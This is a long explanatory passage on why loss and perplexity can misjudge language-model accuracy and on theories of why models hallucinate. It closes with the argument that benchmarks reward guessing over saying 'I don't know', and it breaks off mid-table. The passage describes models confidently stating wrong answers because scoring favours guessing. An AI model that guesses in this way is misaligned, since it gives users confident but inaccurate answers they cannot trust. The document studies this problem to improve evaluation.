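For a wide class of models, there must be errors that barely affect the average. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for a copying task, where right and wrong are easy to define. The model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and must reproduce the string exactly. It always writes the bit to which it assigns the higher probability.

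The proof relies on continuity, a property that *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) established for transformers like those behind most language models. The property concerns two prompts of equal length that end in the same token. For any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ such that if the prompts differ in at most that fraction of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. δ depends on the model but not on the length of the prompts. A single changed token makes up a smaller fraction of a longer prompt, so its possible effect shrinks as the prompt grows.

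Suppose a model correctly copies the first N bits of an endless string α, for every N, and always gives the right bit a probability above one half by some fixed margin. Let β be the same N bits with one of them flipped. When N is larger than 1/δ, the flip changes the model's probabilities by less than the margin, so the model still gives the higher probability to the bits of α at every step. When asked to copy β, it therefore outputs the first N bits of α and gets the flipped bit wrong.

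The log-perplexity of β hardly changes. Veličković and colleagues compute it as the average loss on the bits of β, given the model's own earlier output. All but one of those bits match α, and the model gives them nearly the same probabilities as before. The loss on the flipped bit may be large, but it is limited because the proof assumes that the software keeps every probability above some tiny minimum. If the minimum is 10⁻¹⁰, the loss on the flipped bit is at most 23 nats, which adds at most 0.0023 to the average over 10,000 bits. If the model copies α with certainty, the log-perplexity of the miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer. If it gives each correct bit of α a probability of at least 1 − γ, their log-perplexity can get arbitrarily close to −log(1 − γ) or fall below it.

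Any single mistake would barely change an average over so many tokens. The theorem adds that mistakes are unavoidable, because a model of this kind cannot copy α confidently at every length without miscopying some very similar strings. The argument also covers random sampling, provided that the chance of a mistake anywhere in the string stays small.

The same averaging affects training. The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the parameters, is an average over positions. The bits that match α contribute almost nothing because the model already predicts them nearly perfectly, and the flipped bit's contribution is divided by N. The gradient on β therefore approaches zero even though the model copies β incorrectly. According to the published proof, the prediction error vanishes at every position. This cannot be true of the flipped bit, but the conclusion still holds because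 that bit's contribution is divided by N.

The theorem assumes compact position embeddings, meaning that the numbers encoding a token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the text is. Rotary embeddings, the type in common use, meet this condition. Models that scale their attention with the logarithm of the text's length do not. Pasten and colleagues say that models might also avoid the limit by writing out reasoning that grows with the length of the prompt. The theorem gives no value for δ, so the strings might have to be longer than any that people use.

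Veličković and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on a string of zeros and the same string with a final 1. They used a small transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters. In both models, the probabilities for the two strings converged as the strings grew longer, and so did their log-perplexities. The probability of copying the zeros remained high at most lengths, while the probability of writing the final 1 collapsed. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because the model miscounted the bits and sometimes tried to end its answer early.

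Pasten and colleagues looked for similar behavior in a more practical task. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts, each containing two versions of a Python function that differed by one token, which gave one version a syntax error. When asked whether the code was free of syntax errors, Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its answer between the two versions in only 21% of the pairs, and Microsoft's phi-4 never did. Larger Gemma 3 models changed their answers more often than smaller ones. Continuity or a poor grasp of Python syntax could explain these failures, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

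### How loss mixes accuracy with confidence

Averaging is only one reason perplexity can be a poor guide to accuracy. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on which option the model assigns the highest probability, while perplexity also depends on how high that probability is. Compressing a model to save memory can therefore worsen perplexity without changing accuracy, because it may lower the probability of every option but leave their order the same. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports correlations between perplexity and accuracy under compression that range from 0.77 on HellaSwag to 0.20 on BoolQ.

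Veličković and colleagues derive a formula for a simple case. A model answers questions with two options and always gives its preferred option the same probability, 1 − γ, which is its confidence. It gives the other option γ. On the fraction a of questions that it gets right, the loss is −log(1 − γ). On the rest, the correct option is the one with probability γ, so the loss is −log γ. The average is

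loss = −a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ

The table applies the formula to five models.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.640 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.551 |
| 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.542 |

A developer choosing between the top two models by loss would pick the one that is right 70% of the time over the one that is right 80% of the time. A model with a confidence of 0.95 would need 81% accuracy to match the top model's loss, and one with a confidence of 0.99 would need 87%. A completely confident model would have to be right every time, because a single error makes the loss infinite.

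In that comparison, though, confident errors raise the loss sharply, so the loss does not hide them. The last two rows are more troubling because the model with the lower loss is both more confident and less accurate. It is right only 77% of the time, compared with 90% for the other model.

How much this matters depends on calibration. For a given accuracy, the formula gives the lowest loss when confidence equals accuracy. If two models are both calibrated in this way, the more accurate one always has the lower loss. Base models are nearly calibrated on ordinary text, so the objection is weak there. It is stronger where models are poorly calibrated, as they can be after post-training or on unfamiliar inputs.

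In a second experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a task called parity, to test it on unfamiliar inputs. The training strings had up to 16 bits, and the researchers saved a copy of the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so loss predicted accuracy well. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was also one of the most confident. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial task that is known to be hard for transformers, but it suggests that loss is least reliable when the test differs from the training data.

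### Coverage and repeated attempts

A different weakness of the average appears when a model makes several attempts at a problem. In Best-of-N sampling, the model produces N responses, and a scoring rule, such as a check of a mathematical answer, selects the best. The method fails if good responses are so improbable that none turns up. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this risk with the coverage profile:

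Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete response drawn from the data distribution π, and π̂ is the model. The formula gives the share of responses that are at least N times less probable under the model than under π, so a lower value is better. It compares the ratio with N because a response with a tenth of its probability under π takes about ten times as many attempts to appear.

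The sequence-level KL divergence is the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio, and it equals the reducible loss summed over all the tokens of a response. Coverage depends instead on how often the ratio is very large. For example, a model with a log ratio of 0.5 on every response has a KL divergence of 0.5 and covers every response within ten attempts. A model with a log ratio of 0 on 98% of responses and 20 on the other 2% has a lower KL divergence, 0.4, but would need hundreds of millions of attempts to cover that 2%.

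The mean can also overstate a model's error. If one response in a thousand is of a kind that never appeared in training, a model may assign it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model covers 99.9% of responses.

Chen and colleagues prove a link between the two measures:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

The link is weak for long responses. If a model has a reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token and writes responses of 1,000 tokens, the KL divergence of a whole response is 10 nats. The bound would then guarantee that the model misses at most 10% of responses only if N exceeded 10⁴³. A low loss per token therefore guarantees very little about a long chain of reasoning, even when the model does well.

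### A case in which loss improved and coverage worsened

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through artificial graphs. Each graph had eight intermediate layers of four nodes, and two of those layers offered a choice between an even-numbered and an odd-numbered node. The correct path took the node whose parity matched the layer's number in 90% of the graphs, and the opposite node in the other 10%. The prompt contained a clue to which rule applied, but it was too hard for the models to learn at this stage of training.

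The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved until the model had learned both kinds of graph equally well, then worsened. After that, the model could reduce its loss further only by favoring the common kind.

A simplified calculation shows why. Assume that the model cannot tell the two kinds apart and divides all its probability between the two rules.

| | Equal split | Split of 0.9 and 0.1 |
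|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Cov₅ (share of responses missed) | 0% | 10% |
| Correct on a single attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Correct within five attempts | 96.9% | 94.1% |

The uneven split has less than half the KL divergence and does much better on a single attempt. With five attempts it does slightly worse overall, and it solves only 41% of the rarer graphs. It is perfectly calibrated, but on every rarer graph it gives the wrong path a much higher probability than the right one. A developer can't tell from the loss that the errors all fall on one kind of problem.

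### Why next-token training often gives good coverage anyway

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues is favorable to pretraining. It shows that the model that best fits its training data tends to have good coverage, even when its KL divergence is large. If a model makes a training response at least N times less probable than the true distribution does, its log loss on that response is at least log N nats higher than the true distribution's. A model with many such responses would therefore have a high training loss and could not be the best fit.

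The resulting bound on coverage does not explicitly depend on response length, and part of it shrinks as N grows. For one simplified class of models, the bound depends on the number of pivotal tokens, those that remain hard to predict from the preceding tokens, instead of the total number of tokens. In a second graph experiment, with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, the KL divergence after training grew in proportion to path length, but coverage did not change. A small share of very hard graphs accounted for the large divergence.

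The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, and it applies to the exact best fit to the data. Chen and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent, the step-by-step method of training, can bring back the dependence on length, and that normalizing the step size can remove it. The data must also contain good responses.

Good coverage is most useful when there is a way to check the attempts, as with a mathematical answer or a computer program. This helps explain how pretraining prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which rewards the successful attempts. Someone who asks for a birthday usually gets a single answer and has no way to check it, so giving the correct answer a probability of 5% is hardly better than giving it zero.

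### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

If the average is at fault, one remedy is to average over only the important tokens, as Fang and colleagues do with a measure called LongPPL. A separate evaluator model scores each token twice, once with the full document as context and once with only the most recent 4,096 tokens. A token is kept if the full document raises its log-probability by more than 2 nats and the resulting log-probability is above −2. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the whole document. LongPPL is the perplexity of the model being tested on the remaining tokens.

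The correlation with LongBench scores strengthened from −0.11 to −0.96, and the correlations with the two other benchmarks were −0.86 and −0.84. Bertsch and colleagues also found that LongPPL closely tracked the benchmark scores of their 26 models. These results are strong evidence that the token probabilities already contained information about benchmark performance and that averaging hid it.

However, LongPPL's correlation with LongBench weakened to −0.43 when Fang and colleagues gave tokens graded weights instead of keeping or dropping them. The measure also failed to distinguish between models when each model served as its own evaluator, although a separate 8-billion-parameter evaluator was good enough. The selection rule finds tokens that depend on distant text, which are not always the decisive ones. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compared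 ways of writing out reasoning in fairly short texts, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity reached 0.82.

Coverage is harder to measure because it depends on the unknown true distribution of text. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between saved copies of a model. For each copy, they count how often each rival gives a held-out response at least N times as much probability, then select the copy whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph task, this method found better copies for repeated sampling than choosing the lowest KL divergence did. However, the tournament only compares the copies with each other, so it does not show whether any of them is good.

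Developers can also change the training loss. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) suggests that weighting all tokens equally may contribute to models' difficulties with long texts. Fang and colleagues tried fine-tuning with a loss that multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of its probability given the full context to its probability given a short one, capped at 5. For Llama-2-7B, the best result was a rise from 24% to 46% on LongEval. In other settings the gain was zero, and a few scores fell slightly. The method required about 80% more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, or 36% more with different settings.

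Equal weighting is also well justified because, as *VCORE* (2025) explains, it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss over the whole data distribution. Any other weighting therefore depends on a judgment about which tokens matter, and researchers disagree about this. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) describes one method that favors tokens the model finds unlikely and another that favors tokens it already finds likely, and proposes a third that concentrates on those in between. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) sets the weights from word statistics in the training text instead of the model's predictions.

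*PriFT* (2026) found that weights based on the model's changing predictions can amplify its initial preferences, pushing tokens it already favored toward certainty while others remained improbable. Weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model worked better. Gains from changing the objective during pretraining also look uneven. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) compared three settings of a modified objective, which ended within one point of each other on MMLU after 500 billion tokens. The setting that scored highest on MMLU was the weakest of the three on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when given 64 attempts at each.

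A weighted loss can direct training toward a decisive token, but it cannot add information that the training text lacks. If the text mentions a person's birthday only once, or never, putting extra weight on dates will not enable the model to determine which date is right.

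## The view that learning text statistics makes some false statements unavoidable

Suppose a model has learned that a date follows the words "was born on" but has never seen a particular person's birthday, and that each date is a single token. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is −ln(1/365), or 5.90 nats, whichever date is correct. If it puts 0.9 on one guessed date and divides the rest among the other 364, its loss is 0.11 nats when the guess is right and 8.20 when it is wrong. The guess is right once in 365 times, so the average loss is about 8.2 nats. The even spread has the lowest expected loss of any distribution.

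The even spread is also perfectly calibrated, yet a date sampled from it is wrong 364 times in 365. A lower temperature does not help, because the dates are equally probable and any rule for picking one would be right just as rarely. Answering "I don't know" would avoid the error but raise the loss. If documents that begin this way always give a date, moving half the probability to "I don't know" adds 0.69 nats, and moving all of it makes the loss infinite. Documents also tend to state birthdays without hedging, so a model that imitates them states a wrong date confidently, even though it gave that date a probability of only 0.3%.

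Learning theorists argue that a model that predicts text well will make some false statements, even if its training data contain none. The wrong dates that chatbots gave for Adam Kalai's birthday look like errors of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong dates even though Kalai and colleagues had told it to answer only if it knew.

### Facts that the training text leaves out

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a theorem about arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from the rest of the training data. One of their examples is a post about who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. By contrast, a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can correctly compare 572 with 120,523 without having seen that comparison. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on such systematic facts.

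In this idealized setting, the world does not change, every training document is true, and each contains at most one fact. The n documents are independent draws from one distribution. Some true facts will not appear in them. The missing mass is the probability that a new document contains one of these facts.

We can't observe the missing mass directly, but we can estimate it with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If we set aside one training document at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data is the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once. The document we set aside is a fair stand-in for a new one, so this share is an estimate of the missing mass. It is called the singleton rate, or the monofact rate in Kalai and Vempala's terms. The estimate's error is on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of training documents.

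Kalai and Vempala define calibration over claims instead of tokens. A model is calibrated if the claims it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in new documents. Calibration over tokens would not be enough, because trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated in that sense but mostly produce gibberish rather than plausible falsehoods.

A model cannot distinguish the missing facts from the far more numerous false claims that are equally plausible, so it has to treat them alike. A group of unseen claims with the same probability under the model might contain a few missing facts among many falsehoods. For the model to be calibrated, the group's total probability must match how often those missing facts appear in new documents. The model divides that total evenly among the claims, so nearly all of it falls on falsehoods.

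The simplest version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300·|F|/|H| − 7/√n

|F| and |H| are the numbers of true and false claims. Miscalibration is a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero for a calibrated model. If half of all posts about lunch contain a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the posts it generates about lunch. The third term is tiny there, because the possible combinations of people, foods, places and dates vastly outnumber the true ones. For birthdays, with 364 false dates for every true one, it is 0.82, so this version has little force in the standard example. A later theorem fixed this.

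The bound's most important assumption is that, given the training data, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. This fails when people eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit. Many real facts follow similar patterns, and a model that learns these patterns may make fewer errors than the bound suggests.

Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why many facts may appear only once, even in a corpus that covers much of the web. Developers remove duplicates, and in many power-law distributions a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the sample grows. The second reason is stronger, because removing duplicates raises the singleton rate without removing any fact from the corpus. The remaining documents are also no longer independent draws, so their singleton rate may overestimate the missing mass.

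### Why generating valid text is harder than recognizing it

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument from arbitrary facts to all kinds of errors in their 2025 preprint and its 2026 successor in *Nature*. They compared generating text with the simpler task of deciding whether a given text is valid, and showed that a model that would do badly at the simpler task must also generate errors.

| Symbol | Meaning |
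|---|---|
| V and E | The valid texts and the errors, which together make up a finite set of plausible texts |
| v and m | The number of texts in V and in E |
| p | The distribution of training text, which gives errors a total probability of zero |
| p̂ | The model's distribution |
| err | The probability that the model generates an error, p̂(E) |
| D | The distribution of test items: half are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors drawn evenly from E |
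| T and B | The texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, and all the others |
| err_iiv | The probability of misjudging a text drawn from D ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") |
| δ | The absolute difference between p̂(T) and p(T) |

Any language model can serve as a judge of validity. The rule is to call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/m, that is, if it belongs to T. The theorem is then

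err ≥ 2·err_iiv − v/m − δ

The proof takes five steps.

1. The rule misjudges errors that lie in T and valid texts that lie in B, so err_iiv = D(T∩E) + D(B∩V).
2. Each error has a probability of 1/(2m) under D. If it lies in T, the model generates it with a probability above 1/m, more than twice as much. Therefore p̂(T∩E) ≥ 2D(T∩E).
3. Each valid text has half as much probability under D as under p. Since p gives no probability to errors, 2D(B∩V) = p(B).
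4. T and B together contain all the texts, so p̂(B) differs from p(B) by exactly δ and is at least p(B) − δ. At most v texts in B are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/m, so they account for at most v/m of p̂(B). The rest falls on errors, which gives p̂(B∩E) ≥ 2D(B∩V) − δ − v/m.
5. Adding the results of steps 2 and 4 gives the theorem.

In the birthday example, one date is valid and the other 364 are errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the valid date, which makes err_iiv one half. T is empty, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

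A model that assigns probability 0.9 to a wrong date has a miscalibration δ of 0.9. The theorem then guarantees only that the error rate is at least 10%, although the true rate is over 99.9%. Miscalibration can remove the guarantee of errors, but it does not by itself prevent them.

The same theorem explains why models spell well but get birthdays wrong. A model can learn to recognize misspellings because they follow patterns, so err_iiv is small and the bound allows a very low error rate. Unseen birthdays follow no pattern, so err_iiv stays near one half. The result does not depend on generating text one token at a time. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a model that produced whole documents at once would face the same statistical problem. The theorem therefore does not rely on the explanation, which some researchers suggest, that a model hallucinates because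 it begins a sentence it cannot truthfully finish. Writing token by token may still cause additional errors in transformers, because their computation is limited.

The version with prompts has the same form, but v is now the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and m is the smallest number of wrong ones.

### Miscalibration as the slope of the loss

The theorem would have little force if training usually produced a large δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does not, because δ is the slope of the loss along one simple change to the model. Take the expected loss, L = E[−ln p̂(x)], over texts x drawn from p. Now multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The rescaling divides them all by 1 + (s − 1)·p̂(T), so the new loss is

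L(s) = L(1) − p(T)·ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)·p̂(T))

The derivative of the loss at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. When the model gives the wrong date a probability of 0.9, the slope is 0.9, and lowering that probability reduces the loss.

The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to approximate this rescaling, which is a mild assumption for a large network. It also applies to the loss on the whole distribution of text, not just on the training sample. A model that only reproduced its training documents would make no errors and could have a very low training loss, but its loss on new documents would be infinite. A small δ is a weak form of calibration because δ compares the two distributions at only one threshold.

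### The singleton bound

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the theorem into a numerical bound. Each prompt, such as a request for a particular person's birthday, has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible ones. The training text sometimes abstains instead, and abstentions always count as valid. The singleton rate sr is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

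err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the proof, given in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, the correct answers to unseen prompts have no influence on training, so they can be treated as if they were chosen afterward. The model then misjudges, on average, half of the test items about those prompts, whatever rule it uses to judge validity. Therefore 2·err_iiv is at least about as large as the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

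The bound is informative only with a great deal of data. The table assumes a singleton rate of 0.2 and 364 wrong answers per prompt.

| Training examples (N) | Term for sample size | Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None (the formula gives −0.71) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 |

For large N, no proof could raise the bound much. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorizes every answer in the training data, abstains as often as the text does, and otherwise guesses uniformly at random. At N = 100 million, its error rate is at most 0.201.

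This learner gets every singleton right and errs only on prompts whose answers it never saw. Singletons matter only because they indicate how many such prompts there are. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That wording can mislead, because the singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If one birthday appears eight times and two others appear once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although two of the three birthdays are singletons.

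Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem either. If writers say "I don't know" 30% of the time when discussing an unfamiliar person's birthday, a calibrated model will abstain 30% of the time and guess otherwise. Writers abstain based on what they don't know rather than what the model doesn't know, and an obituary writer, for example, usually knows the date.

### Errors that do not come from missing facts

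Some errors concern information that the training text contains or implies. In the theory, these can arise because the model is a poor fit for the task. A trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" sees only the last two words, so it gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities as it would after "He lost it". If both prompts are equally common and these are the only two options, its error rate is one half, however much text it trains on. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version for questions with one correct answer and at least C options:

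err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

Here opt is the lowest misjudgment rate that any model of the given type could achieve with any threshold. In the trigram example, opt is one half and C is 2.

DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", as did Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose answers went as high as 7. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's errors mainly to a poor model, because DeepSeek-R1 gets the count right and presumably had similar training data.

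The preprint adds three other causes:

- Some questions are too hard to compute. A request to decrypt a message has a definite answer, but without the key no practical algorithm may be able to find it.
- A prompt may differ from anything common in the training text. Asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, some models may give a wrong answer because the question is rare in that form.
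- The training data may contain falsehoods, which the theorems exclude. Base models repeat some of them, though post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

More training text would help with errors caused by missing facts but would do little for errors in counting letters. Kalai and Vempala note that errors that contradict a document in the prompt are also avoidable in principle, since a system could check its answer against the document.

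### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have tested the bound on small models with data they controlled. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items about a film: an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. They drew each fact's frequency from Pareto distributions, in which a few facts are very common and most are rare. They trained each model on 10,000 samples and had it generate 10,000 new lists. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

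This is compatible with the bound, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. But a bigram model no longer conditions on the actor when it generates the director, so it can combine details from two real films into a false one. Data with more repetition contain fewer distinct films to combine. The rise in hallucination may therefore reflect a poor model as well as missing facts.

Miao and Kearns next fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on artificial biographies. They generated 10,000 biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, and sampled from them to create training sets with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Models trained on sets with lower singleton rates again hallucinated less, and they learned the facts faster.

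In one experiment, Miao and Kearns changed calibration while holding the singleton rate fixed. Late in the fine-tuning of the smaller T5 model, on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Accuracy on prompted questions stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly. They suggest that the repetition concentrated probability on well-learned facts, so the model generated uncertain ones less often.

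The two GPT-2 models reacted differently. Late repetition increased their hallucinations, and only repetition at the start of fine-tuning reduced them, by 8 to 10%. This result is more relevant to most current assistants because they use the same kind of one-directional transformer as GPT-2. It is consistent with the theorem, under which a miscalibrated model can make fewer errors but doesn't have to, and it means developers can't count on miscalibration to reduce hallucinations.

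The experiments support a link between rare facts and hallucination, but they are weaker evidence for the bound itself. Miao and Kearns did not test whether the inequality held exactly, and the size of the effects varied considerably between models. They also fine-tuned existing models instead of pretraining new ones. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper.

### Innovation and the calibration condition

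The bounds so far don't rule out a model that avoids false statements simply by being miscalibrated. Das and Srivastava (May 2026) showed in *Innovation* that, in Kalai and Vempala's setting, miscalibration can achieve this only if the model never generates anything new. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model generates a statement absent from its training data. Every false statement is an innovation, because the training data are all true. They prove that the converse nearly holds.

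Suppose there are at most K true statements in the world, and let |U| be the number of statements absent from the training data. If all of the absent statements are equally likely to be true, each has a chance of at most K/|U|. A model that gives any of them a positive probability therefore has a positive hallucination rate, with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. With a probability of at least 1 − η,

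hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(η|U|))

If one unseen statement in 10,000 is true and η is 0.01, at least 99% of the probability the model gives to new statements falls on false ones. The formula does not include calibration or the amount of training data. Calibration is relevant only as one cause of innovation, since a calibrated model must give some probability to every true statement, including those it has not seen.

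Das and Srivastava's result is more general than Kalai and Vempala's but depends even more on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that correctly works out an unfamiliar sum, for example, has innovated without hallucinating, but the theorem excludes this case because it allows no rules from which a model could infer new truths. Converting the result back into a bound based on missing mass also weakens it by a factor of K + 1, so the bound is close to zero if there are millions of true statements.

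To test how well the link holds outside the theory, they trained small word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. People and four language models judged whether each output could be a review, and the share of outputs that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about factual errors because the judges checked whether the text made sense, not whether it was true.

### Fabricated references and limited storage

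Invented references are harder to explain by the singleton rate. Authors publicize their work, so an article's details tend to appear on personal pages, in publication indexes and in other articles. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet fabricated references have been one of the most prominent kinds of hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum, so errors on repeated facts do not contradict it. They suggest that the cause may be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Kalai and Vempala had already suggested that limited capacity might be a cause. Even a network with many more parameters than there are articles must also use them for everything else it learns. This would justify letting a model consult a database of facts as it writes, even if that database were built entirely from the model's own training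 data.

Storing a rare fact barely lowers a model's average loss. Failing to store a birthday that appears once in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens adds 5.90 nats at one position, which raises the average loss by about 6 × 10⁻¹³ nats. A model could fail to store a billion such facts and have an average loss only 0.0006 nats higher. Storing a fact that appears 20 times lowers the loss 20 times as much, but learning a pattern that improves predictions at millions of positions lowers it far more. If capacity is scarce, training will tend to leave out rare facts first, even though the text contains them.

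Repetition also affects how fast models learn. Miao and Kearns cite work by Zucchet and colleagues (2025) in which factual recall plateaued for part of training and improved sooner when some facts were much more common than others. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later, according to a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues that Kalai and colleagues summarize.

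The reply about references is plausible, but it makes the theory less predictive. The singleton bound predicts a class of facts on which base models should fail. But any error on a repeated fact can be attributed to a poor model, and the theorem doesn't indicate which repeated facts a network will fail to retain. Explaining that would require experiments on storage and learning.

### Whether a model can avoid false statements by abstaining

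Other theorems appear to reach a stronger conclusion. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited by Kalai and colleagues, use computability theory to argue that hallucination is inevitable. For any list of programs, one can define a task in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from program 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 differs from program 2's output, and so on. Every program on the list, including any language model, then gets at least one question wrong. The argument counts any output other than the correct answer as an error, including "I don't know". It also gives no error rate, and the questions a model gets wrong might be ones nobody would ask.

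Another line of work studies a learner that sees only valid sentences of an unknown language and gets no feedback on its mistakes. Such a learner cannot in general identify the language. As Das and Srivastava recount, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) showed that it can still eventually generate only valid new sentences. For many classes of languages, however, a model that goes beyond its training data must either generate some invalid sentences or miss part of the range of valid ones. Researchers call this a trade-off between consistency and breadth.

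Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a fixed database could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text very badly. The theorem requires this, because a model without errors must have a large δ whenever the bound would otherwise be positive.

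The two sides disagree mainly about what a model has to do. Errors are unavoidable if it must answer every question or produce every kind of valid text, but not if it may abstain, so the theorems are compatible. The database program is too limited to be a useful assistant, but the memorizing learner from the singleton proof suggests a better one. It has a list of the answers it has seen, so it could abstain on every other prompt instead of guessing. It would lose only the one guess in 365 that is correct.

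Pretraining penalizes this change. A model that puts 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and leaves 1% for the dates has an extra loss of 4.6 nats each time the text goes on to give an unknown birthday. Post-training need not use this loss, so an assistant can stop imitating how often people state dates. It would then be miscalibrated as a predictor of text, but it could still report accurately how likely its answers are to be right. Unlike the memorizing learner, a neural network keeps no explicit list of what it has seen. To abstain on the right questions, it has to distinguish the facts it has learned from those it hasn't, and later training has to reward it for saying "I don't know" when it lacks the fact.

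## The view that training and tests reward guessing

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to say when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that current practice often teaches it to guess instead. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure therefore scores higher than one that knows just as much but abstains. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and the versions they release. On this view, false statements originate in pretraining, and later training fails to remove them because the scoring rewards guessing.

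### Why a guess beats an abstention

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Let P(r) be the probability that answer r is correct, given the information available to the model. The expected score of r is then P(r), and the expected score of an abstention is 0.

At least one response other than an abstention must be correct. If there are R responses that aren't abstentions, their probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1, so the one most likely to be correct has a probability of at least 1/R. That is more than zero, so the best guess always has a higher expected score than an abstention.

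The advantage of guessing can be tiny. A model that guesses 10,000 unknown birthdays will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and will score about 27 points more than a model that always answers "I don't know". The proof also applies to models that can search the web, because searches sometimes fail. It does not apply to questions whose expected answer is that nobody can tell. The proof shows only which strategy earns the most points, and experiments are needed to determine whether training leads models to adopt it.

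### What popular tests reward

To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that featured on four prominent leaderboards in June 2025.

| Tests | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the correct option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | The correct option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the reference | None |
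| Humanity's Last Exam | The correct option or an equivalent answer | None |
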